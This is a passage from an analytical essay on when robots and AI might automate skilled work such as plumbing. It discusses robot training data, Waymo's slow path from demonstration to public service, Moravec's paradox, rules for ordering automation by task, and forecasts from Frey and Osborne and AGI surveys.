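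Goldberg doubted that robots could learn manual skills from video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but it is very hard to work out exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, and small errors ruin a grip. Video also doesn't record force, such as how hard a plumber pulls on a wrench.

The evidence since then favours human recordings more than Goldberg expected. GEN-1 was pretrained without any robot data, and then needed about an hour of it to learn both a new task and the robot's own body. Devices on the hands avoid much of the trouble with flat video because they capture the hand's movement directly. Human recordings may even be better than teleoperation in one way, since teleoperators can't feel what the robot touches and so work slowly and clumsily. Figure's comparison of 9% with 56%, which involved a whole humanoid in real homes, also supports using human recordings.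 According to Fox, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as the previous version had needed for a comparable behaviour. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to navigate from human video alone.

Missing force data may matter less than it seems. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. Touch is probably more important in plumbing, because an over-tightened brass nut looks much like a properly tightened one until it splits, whereas it is easy to see whether a key has gone in.

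Simulation works well for balance and walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a movement controller that trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 environments at once, before running on real robots. Goldberg accepts this but argues that handling objects is different, because friction and tiny deformations decide whether a glass stays in the hand, and simulators get them slightly wrong. Generalist left simulated data out of GEN-1.5's pretraining. It did show that a demonstration from a simulator can tell the robot what to do, but the skill to do it came from real recordings. A corroded nut would be hard for any simulator to reproduce, since its grip on the thread depends on decades of rust.

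In April 2025 Physical Intelligence trained versions of one model with parts of the data left out. Without recordings from many other homes, the success rate in familiar settings fell from 83% to 57%. Leaving out pictures and text from the web barely changed that rate, at 82%, but the robot followed instructions in unfamiliar settings 80% of the time instead of 94%. Web data seems to help a robot recognise what someone is asking for much more than it helps the robot move its hands.

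Goldberg favours putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using a combination of learning and conventional engineering, so that they collect data while earning money. Goldberg has a stake in this method as a co-founder of Ambi, but it has a good record in parcel sorting. It suits plumbing badly because customers won't let a robot practise on their pipes until it is nearly good enough for the job.

### Humanoid robots on building sites

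Robot trials on building sites have started with walking and looking. In July 2026 the Japanese contractor Shimizu tested a humanoid on the Tokyo site of what will be the country's tallest building. It patrolled with a camera at one metre per second, along a route staff had set in advance (Quirke, 2026, *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*). This fits Rivière and Denain's finding that moving around is robots' most mature skill, because an error of ten centimetres rarely matters when crossing a room. The trial is weak evidence of whether the robot could do a tradesperson's work.

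The usual argument for humanoids on building sites is that wheels can't climb stairs. But most legged humanoids have to keep balancing, so unlike wheeled robots, they fall if their motors stop. Figure's current model weighs 61 kilograms. Agility Robotics, which already has humanoids at work, keeps them inside safety enclosures. It once traced a series of falls to a circuit board that slowly bent with use until crouching pulled out a cable. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, and would matter in plumbing, where workers crouch for much of the day.

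Heat also limits how long humanoids can work. Operators of Unitree's G1, one of the most common models, get 5 to 15 minutes of work from it before it has to stop for about 10 minutes, according to Understanding AI. The G1 is cheap, and better motors may fix this. Figure's robot can run for five hours and carry 20 kilograms, a load limit that is high enough for most pipework but not for a cast-iron bath.

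Shimizu says its humanoids will learn to paint from human workers. Single-purpose painting robots in Singapore already cover large walls quickly but leave the corners and edges to people, so a humanoid would have to paint those well to be worth buying.

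## Driverless cars, and the time from demonstration to wide use

Learning to drive takes most people months of practice. A driverless car has to work on streets its maker doesn't control, much as a household robot has to work in unfamiliar kitchens. Engineers demonstrated driverless cars decades ago and passengers now ride in them every day, so we can measure how long it took to get from demonstration to daily use.

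### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

The roboticist Rodney Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway, outside Munich, in 1987. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose car could cross 150 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself. No car finished, and the best one, from Carnegie Mellon University, went 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five of 23 finalists completed a 132-mile desert course. DARPA held a third race in November 2007 on the streets of a closed air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules. Brooks thinks people began to see such cars as practical then.

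Google started its own project in 2009, which later became the company Waymo. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode in one of its cars on a public road without a driver, which Waymo (2020) describes as a world first. The company launched a taxi service in late 2018 with a safety driver in every car. A few hundred selected customers began riding without one in the summer of 2019, according to TTNews' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in a 50-square-mile area around Phoenix.

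It took 13 years to get from the last DARPA race to a public service without drivers, and spreading that service has taken six more so far. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which expected a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued. Rides had been doubling every five months, but the next doubling took about 19 months, and in November 2026 Waymo was giving a little over half a million a week. Its cars drive roughly one in every 15,000 of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

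### Why a working demonstration wasn't enough

By 2007 the best cars could handle ordinary traffic, but they still had to learn to handle rare situations, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will meet one of them every 1,000 miles. If engineers solve 900 of them, the car will still get into trouble every 10,000 miles. Finding the remaining problems is slow too, because a test fleet that drives 5,000 miles a day needs 200 days on average to meet each kind once. Waymo's present fleet drives about four million miles a week, enough to meet each kind about four times.

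Waymo also had to show that its cars were safe, and serious crashes are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. On comparable city streets, human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, according to Waymo. By the same 3/n rule that put a limit on the phone-packing robot's failure rate, a fleet with a perfect record would have to drive

3 ÷ 0.21 = 14.3 million miles

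to show that it does better than people. Waymo's published data covered 7.1 million miles in December 2023 and 22.2 million by June 2024, according to *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency*. It could not have passed this test until more than three years after it opened the service. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the same test for deaths takes 300 million miles, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

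Over 271.3 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Their rate of serious crashes was 95% lower. Waymo made this comparison itself and raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In an interview for Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so an older system drove many of those miles.

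Waymo made driving easier to automate by mapping each area in advance. The car compares what its sensors detect with a stored map of lanes, kerbs and signals, so it has less to work out while driving. But Waymo has to map every new city, and the map becomes wrong when a road crew closes a lane.

Driverless cars can also get help from a person in situations their software may not handle correctly. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If each request takes two minutes and the cars average 15 miles an hour, remote staff spend one hour helping for every 400 hours of driving. That is far less labor than one driver per car, though it leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

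### The cost of cars and the need for permits

Copying the software to another car costs almost nothing, but the company still has to buy the car. If a car with its sensors costs $150,000 and gives 20 rides a day for five years, it costs $4.11 a ride, compared with $1.10 for an ordinary $40,000 car. A taxi driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride. The driverless car saves about $7 a ride, from which the company has to pay for maps, depots and remote staff. If the car cost $400,000, the saving would almost disappear, so cheaper sensors mattered as much as better software.

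Waymo's cars also drove 47.9% of their California miles without passengers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using the cars to prepare for new areas.

Waymo opened first in Arizona, which had lighter rules than California. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles controls where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission controls paid rides. In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand its service from five counties to 18, but the company plans to do so gradually.

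### The freeway order of November 2026

Engineers first demonstrated a self-driving car on a freeway in the 1980s, but Waymo did not offer freeway rides in California until November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026, after videos showed its cars driving through traffic cones. The company recalled its software and updated it to handle road closures better, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from the end of July.

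On November 5, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five of its 13 operating areas that had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on city streets continue.

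Freeways are easy places to demonstrate driverless cars because they have no pedestrians or crossings. But stopping in a lane of 65-mile-an-hour traffic is dangerous, so a car that can't handle a situation there can't safely stop and wait for help, as it usually can on a city street. Road crews also move cones overnight, which makes the stored map unreliable. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake, as with the three cars in one closure.

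Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Its safety figures couldn't show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways, because the human crash rates they use exclude freeways. The earlier pause in freeway rides may also have slowed Waymo's growth. Its weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September, after the pause had ended.

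### What companies forecast

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | The public could ride in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford, 2016: a large fleet for ride-hailing by 2021 | Argo AI, the driverless-car company Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within a few years, enough for a million rides a day | Just over 70,000 rides a day in late 2026, eight years later |
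| Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, 2019: a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with its own staff in the cars |

Brin was wrong by about three years. The forecasts of large fleets missed by much more, which suggests that companies underestimated the time needed to spread the service even more than the time needed to make the cars work. These failures are well known, so they may make the average forecast look worse than it was. Companies raising money also had a reason to sound confident, as robot makers do today. David Reger, who runs Neura Robotics, expects robots to take over every physical task in two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*.

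### Electric motors and the forty-year delay

An invention can also spread slowly after it works well. The best-known case is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in 1881. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920.

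In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft, the building had to be strong enough to carry it, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Many early electric factories replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, as *The Productivity Paradox* describes, so they gained little.

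The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and switch off the ones they weren't using. But this meant rebuilding the factory, which made little sense while the old one still worked. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that productivity growth accelerated by about five percentage points in the decade after 1919, and that David found a link between that acceleration and the new motors.

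### Does the comparison hold for offices and trades?

An office that gives staff an AI agent but keeps its old procedures is like a factory with one big motor. As in the audit example, the saving is limited because people still have to check the work. The debt-recovery firm Garfield.Law is more like a new factory, because its founders designed the service around the software. To do the same, an established firm would have to change who reviews documents, what it charges and how it trains juniors.

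These changes should take much less than forty years, since a firm doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out, but they won't be instant. Credit scoring took decades to spread, though much of that delay came from a lack of records, and most offices now keep theirs on computers. Brooks says adoption is also slow because some customers don't want to change how they work to suit new software.

In construction, the closest equivalent to rebuilding a factory to suit robots is making parts of the building indoors. A leaking pipe in an old house has to be fixed where it is, so repair robots would have to work in houses as they are, as driverless cars had to work on existing roads.

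The robotics researcher Matthias Plappert argued in 2026, with good reason, that general-purpose robots are like driverless cars but harder. A car controls little more than its steering and speed and mainly has to avoid touching things, while a robot's hand has many joints and has to touch things with the right force. Roads also have lane markings and written rules. When Figure's robots did chores in unfamiliar homes this year, they succeeded in 56% of trials, which may put them at a similar stage to driverless cars in the 2005 desert race, when five of 23 finished. Public driverless rides came 15 years after that race, and the same delay would bring robots to the public in about 2041.

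Robots may not need that long, because their developers start with far better models than the DARPA teams had. Some robots now learn a simple task from an hour of data. That clearly shortens the time to a demonstration, but it's less certain to shorten the time from demonstration to reliable product. Epoch AI found early this year that robots in commercial use mostly did simpler tasks that purpose-built machines could already do well.

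Errors are also less serious in many tasks than in driving. A badly folded towel takes a minute to refold, so a company could sell a laundry robot that fails on one towel in twenty and improve it with the data it collects. Waymo, by contrast, had to pay safety drivers for years before it could remove them. Mistakes in painting are similarly minor, but gas fitting and electrical wiring are closer to driving, since a mistake can kill someone.

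Office software can also spread without new machines. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, though most of that use was assistance, not automation. If an AI agent could reliably prepare tax returns unsupervised, thousands of firms could start using it within weeks, subject to the rules on who signs the returns. Automation can spread this way in the trades only where the machines already exist, as with the kits that let ordinary excavators dig by themselves. The United States has roughly half a million plumbers and pipefitters. A factory making 50,000 robots a year would need ten years to build one for each of them, or five years to build enough if each robot could work two shifts.

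## Rules for predicting which tasks come last

Nobody knows when robots will take over plumbing, so forecasters rely on rules about what makes a task hard for machines. A good rule should at least match how automation has gone so far, and five kinds of work provide a rough test. Software took over much of consumer lending decades ago. AI agents now help people analyse companies and interpret regulations, but people still check the results and make the decisions. Bricklaying robots are in small pilots, and no robot repairs leaking pipes in old houses.

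### Moravec's paradox

The best-known rule comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in Arvind Narayanan's essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have spent about a billion years getting better at sensing the world and moving through it, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Walking across a room feels easier than algebra because evolution has made nearly everyone very good at walking, while humans started doing algebra only recently.

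Many people now use "Moravec's paradox" to mean that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* distinguishes this broader claim from what Moravec probably meant, which was that reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take a great deal. The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

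The popular version of Moravec's paradox implies that a backflip should be easy for machines, because few people can do one. Moravec, however, expected movement to be hard for them. Robots can now do backflips, yet many struggle with stairs or a glass of water, according to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, told a conference that robots do complex tasks well in controlled settings, an explanation that doesn't depend on evolution. A backflip needs only a flat floor, whereas a glass may be wet, full or stuck behind a plate.

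Both versions correctly put bricklaying and pipe repair after the desk work, but the popular version gets the order of the desk work wrong. It implies that software should have replaced takeover advisers and tax lawyers before consumer loan officers, because advisers and lawyers take longer to train. Neither version explains why some excavators already dig with no one in the cab while bricklaying robots are still in pilots.

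### Erdil's rule about variation between people

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to turn the evolutionary story into something a forecaster could measure. The argument has four steps:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to store. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution therefore can't have written our skills into our genes directly, and can only have shaped how the brain is built and how it learns.
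2. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ in the first 30 years of life. The largest AI systems already use more computation than that in training, and far more data. Where people still do better, the brain must have a better way of learning.
3. Evolution had the time and the reason to improve learning only for skills that are old and that matter for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and handling things.
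4. People differ little in those skills, because natural selection pushed everyone towards the same high standard.

The rule is that the wider the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the earlier AI will take over the task. Erdil treats this as one signal among several. The amount of training data also matters, because plenty of data can make up for a worse way of learning.

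Readers who commented on the essay disputed the fourth step. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could match however much they trained. Another replied that evolution selected for walking and running, where the gap is modest. The fastest marathon takes about two hours and a walker needs about nine, 4.5 times as long, whereas an ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as much thinking time as a champion would still lose. But running times and chances of winning at chess are measured on different scales, so the comparison doesn't show which gap is larger.

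Luck is a bigger problem for the rule. Investors' results vary enormously, but it can take a century of returns to show that a fund manager has any skill. Someone who applied the rule to those results would conclude that evolution neglected stock-picking and that AI will soon master it, even though much of the variation is noise.

In December 2024, Erdil used the rule to predict some of the work that AI would partly or fully automate early and some that it would take over late.

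| Work | Expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Borne out in mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems; expert reviewers have rejected agents' open-ended AI research |
| Software engineering | Early | Largely borne out for writing code, which people still direct and review |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Borne out for pictures, one of the first AI products to spread; harder to judge for novels, since readers disagree about what is good |
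| Parts of senior management that a person can do remotely | Early | Not borne out so far |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Borne out so far for plumbing |

Erdil expected AI to make managers much more productive without replacing them, for social and legal reasons, so the management entry is hard to disprove. Driving is a clearer exception. Erdil expected jobs that rely heavily on perception and movement to resist automation, but Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, although a car, unlike a robot plumber, rarely has to touch anything.

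On the five test cases, the rule does about as well as Moravec's. It correctly predicts that desk work is automated before manual work, but it doesn't explain why lending was automated so long before company analysis, where the best people stand out at least as much as they do in lending.

### Narayanan's objections

Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) summarises Narayanan's view, from a January 2026 essay, that the paradox reflects what AI researchers value more than any fact about tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers solve these every day, but few people write about them. Many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or predicting share prices, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. The tasks that get attention are those that are easy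 for one and hard for the other, such as football, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and searching the web, which is the reverse.

Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 tasks:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 40 | 10 |
| Hard for people | 10 | 40 |

Across all 100, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is

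(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.6

so what is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Researchers who discuss only the 20 mismatches will find a correlation of −1, a perfect Moravec's paradox.

Narayanan also objects that nobody had tested the paradox. Several studies from 2026 have now partly tested it, and their results mostly contradict the popular version. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared which puzzles people and AI models found hard, using arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku and two other kinds. The correlation between people and models was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models correlated with one another at 0.60 to 0.72, so people were about as similar to the models as the models were to each other. The results for individual kinds of puzzle are much less certain. For Sudoku, the correlation between people and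 GPT was only 0.17, with a margin of error that runs from clearly negative to clearly positive.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found a similar pattern in computer work. Among tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for AI agents, compared with 44.4% of tasks that would take less than half an hour. Much of this may be because long tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. The exceptions were short tasks that depend on seeing and reacting, such as closing a pop-up window that moves. A person does that without thinking, but an agent working from occasional screenshots can't do it reliably.

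A few results from *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well models work out what other people think and feel, fit the paradox better. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly matched how often two human experts agreed on the answer. But on some questions where the experts always agreed, the models were right less than 30% of the time. Expert agreement measures how clear a question is, which isn't quite the same as how easy it is.

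All these tests took place on a screen, so they can't settle whether Moravec was right that handling objects is harder for machines than thinking. Within desk work, tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for AI, so the popular version of his claim looks wrong. The exceptions involve perception or common sense, much as Moravec would have expected, which gives his original claim some support.

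The selection problem is also less serious for someone forecasting jobs than for someone making a claim about all tasks. Employers don't pay people to measure the brightness of pictures, because light meters already do it. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines have mostly left the labour market, and a forecaster needs to know about those that remain. A better test would therefore sample tasks from real jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are asking workers to evaluate AI on more than 3,000 labour-market tasks, so the selection at least doesn't depend on which problems researchers prefer to study.

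Narayanan's last objection is that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until accuracy at recognising objects jumped around 2012. In the 1980s, before Moravec's book, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that jump, but they lacked suitable hardware. Robot hands could improve just as suddenly. When Physical Intelligence presented its attempts to get robots to spread peanut butter and turn a key, it used the paradox to explain why those tasks are hard for them.

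That objection seems right about capability, but plumbers have less reason to worry than it suggests. Physical Intelligence's robots still failed nearly half of their attempts, and Waymo took 13 years to go from a convincing demonstration to a public service. Narayanan also argues that adoption is slow, and concludes that society will have time to react without having to predict breakthroughs. That's true of a government planning unemployment benefits, but less so of a 17-year-old choosing a trade, who has to guess what will happen over about 45 years.

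### Schaal's index

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's ideas into scores for about 19,000 tasks in the US government's O*NET catalogue. Three language models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four factors, where 2 always means easier to automate:

- Variation: how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task.
- Data: how many digital examples of the task exist.
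- Tacit knowledge: how little experience the task needs.
- Brain advantage: how little the task depends on touch, movement, social understanding or common sense.

A task's exposure is the plain average of its four scores. A pipe repair that scored 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have an exposure of 0.25, and a simple loan decision that scored 1, 2, 1 and 2 would have 1.5. Schaal then averaged the exposures of the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice.

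In Schaal's index, management, science and engineering are the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction are the least. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one in which GPT-4 and people rated what language models could speed up. It correlates negatively with Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast, so occupations that looked exposed then tend to look safe now.

The low scores for construction are weak evidence for Moravec's paradox, because the instructions partly built them in. The instructions listed touch and physical movement as things that make a task hard to automate, and gave "repair plumbing in residential buildings" as an example of a 0. Schaal accepts that such examples may have influenced some scores. The models also could not account for how regular a workplace is. Workers in one of the five least exposed occupations repair the heat-resistant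 linings of furnaces, which is close to the steelworks job that the bricklaying company FBR hopes to automate.

### The verification rule

Narayanan suggests that the real limit on AI reasoning may be a lack of "verifiers", or ways to check whether an answer is right. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each, but a program that wrote millions of legal arguments couldn't find out at once which were good. The rule is that AI will take over a task early if people or software can check the work quickly and cheaply, because AI can then practise it.

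This explains the order of the desk work much better than Moravec's paradox does. It fits mathematics and software, where proof checkers and automatic tests show within seconds whether the work is right, and regulations, where finding out may take years. Company analysis falls in between. The order depends on how many checked examples a developer can get, so a slow check does little harm if somebody ran it long ago. In lending, for example, each loan takes years to play out, but lenders already had the results of thousands of old ones.

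The rule that easily checked tasks are automated first fails badly on manual work. A plumber can check a joint by turning the water back on, so by this rule pipe repair should have been automated before legal advice.

The rule also needs to account for the time and materials each attempt takes. A program can try a million proofs in a day if it has enough computers. A robot that needs five minutes to make a joint, test it and take it apart can make about 105,000 attempts a year running nonstop, so a million attempts would take nine and a half years. A hundred robots could finish in five weeks, but they would use up many fittings and practice only on clean, new joints. Simulated practice takes little time and uses no fittings, but simulators don't model friction and rust well. A better rule is that AI will take over a task early if it can make many realistic attempts with little time and material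 and find out whether each one worked. This rule roughly fits all five cases.

### The cost rule

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person doing it. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out when this happens for computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images. An employer should automate a task if the system costs less over its life than the labour it replaces:

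labour cost = yearly pay × share of time on the task × number of workers × 4.55

The 4.55 is the sum of five years of savings, with later years counted slightly less because the employer could have invested the money elsewhere at 5%.

In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. With benefits, that labour costs about $95,000 over five years. A custom vision system takes $1,765,000 of engineering to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.9 million over five years, excluding data and computing. The bakery would need roughly 150 bakers to break even. Even a bare-bones system, built by a small team with free data and computing, would cost about $720,000 and need 38 bakers to break even.

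Svanberg and colleagues applied this to 414 visual tasks across US businesses, after asking workers how accurate a system would have to be. The tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for all 414. That share rose to 49% with the bare-bones costs, and would be 88% if one system could serve every firm in the country. *The last mile problem in AI*, which two of the researchers later wrote for Brookings, describes the result as automation in two phases. There is a burst while firms automate the tasks already worth automating, then a slower stage that depends on cheaper systems or new business models.

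Much of the same team has since revised the calculation in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) so that firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Partial automation is often cheaper because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. For a simple yes-or-no visual task, four times as much data, five times as much training and a model 20 times larger raised the share of labour replaced from 80% to only 91%.

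In the new model, when each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of visual tasks, measured by pay, and full automation accounts for only 2.4 points of that. If firms in the same industry group share a system, the 10.8% rises to 96.7%. The earlier model's figure was 23%, but the two models calculate costs differently, so the drop to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation has become more expensive. In both studies, whether firms share systems affects the results far more than any other assumption.

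General-purpose models have made it much easier for firms to share one system. In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues thought such models unlikely to replace specialised vision systems entirely, partly because firms keep their images private. But a baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a model about it, without any engineering. At one cent a photograph, 50 photographs a day for 300 days would cost $150 a year. The bakery might still save very little, because bakers look at the flour while they tip it into the mixer, and automating a check is worthwhile only if the check takes time away from other work.

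The cost rule works well for lending, where one scoring system can serve millions of applicants, and for bricklaying, where each expensive machine has to stay busy to pay for itself. A pipe-repair robot would have even more trouble recovering its cost, since it would spend much of its day travelling between houses.

The rule gives the wrong answer for company analysis and regulations unless the calculation includes the time people spend checking the output. With that time included, the rule fits all five cases, though partly because it is close to a definition, since firms generally do automate what is cheaper to automate. The hard part is predicting the costs. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that half of visual tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if systems became 50% cheaper every year, but fewer than half would be by 2042 if systems became 10% cheaper every year.

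### Frey and Osborne's forecast, 13 years later

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the most famous forecast of this kind. Its rule was that computers could take over almost any task, given enough data, unless the task needed perception and handling in messy surroundings, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. With help from experts at an Oxford workshop, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on how those labels related to the skills each occupation needs, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations. They rated 47% of US employment as high risk over "perhaps a decade or two", as quoted in a version of the study for Finland by ETLA, a Finnish economic research institute.

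| Occupation | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 98% | Software decides many simple loans, but there are about as many officers as in 2010 |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | Audit firms use AI mostly for administration and research, and a person still signs |
| Bricklayers | 82% | Small pilots |
| Plumbers | 35% | No robot does repairs |
| Financial analysts | 23% | The best agent scores about 69% on a test of analysts' questions, and people check its work |
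| Electricians | 15% | Robots can plug in some cables in laboratories |
| Compliance officers | 8% | Models roughly match legal experts on short written assessments, and people decide |

The Brier score is commonly used to grade forecasts like these. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Machines haven't taken over any of the seven occupations, so Frey and Osborne score 0.39.

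They might fairly object that they were estimating what technology could do, not whether employers would use it. If we generously count all four desk occupations as automatable today, the score improves to 0.32, which is still worse than answering 50% every time. But these seven occupations aren't a fair sample of the 702. Including nurses, dentists and primary school teachers, to whom the model also gave very low probabilities, would improve its score. Two decades from 2013 also run to 2033, so the work of loan officers and accountants could still be automated in time, as the model predicted.

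Frey and Osborne's forecast made its worst mistakes about creative work. It gave mathematicians a 4.7% chance of computerisation, and software developers 4% or 13% depending on the type of software. They thought creativity would resist automation because nobody could state creative values precisely enough to program them. That wasn't necessary in mathematics and software, where a proof checker or a test can identify a good answer without a theory of what makes it creative.

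They were right that cluttered homes would be hard for robots, so their 82% probability of automation for bricklayers is puzzling. The model may have given too much weight to how little creativity or persuasion the job seems to need. Some of its estimates also contradicted its training labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that restaurant servers were labeled not automatable but received a 94% probability of automation. Plumbers had the same label and received 35%.

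Frey and Osborne's scores also did poorly at predicting who would lose work. Svanberg and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of such measures with the risk of unemployment in different occupations between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1% of the variation, while the best measure, Svanberg and colleagues' own, explained 10.9%. This is a crude test, because a worker whose tasks disappear may move to other tasks in the same firm, and because much of the technology that Frey and Osborne had in mind had barely spread by 2020.

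## Forecasts of when skilled work will be automated

Frey and Osborne gave each occupation its own probability of automation, but most newer forecasts predict the year when AI as a whole will reach a single milestone. Those years range from 2027 to the 2050s, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions.

### The question behind each date

The most precisely worded question comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. In April and May 2026 the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count, an AI system on sale to the public has to meet two conditions:

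- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

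Expert forecasts imply that AGI becomes as likely as not somewhere in the late 2050s, later than the often-quoted date of 2050. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance the experts gave that AGI won't come this century. Including it makes the chance about 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065. The calculation is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.

Under this definition, AI that beat the best professionals in every desk occupation except one would not count as AGI. But a system that cost five times as much as a person would count, although no employer would pay $300,000 a year to replace a $60,000 analyst. Many analysts could therefore lose work before the panel agreed that AGI existed, and some lower-paid jobs could survive afterward.

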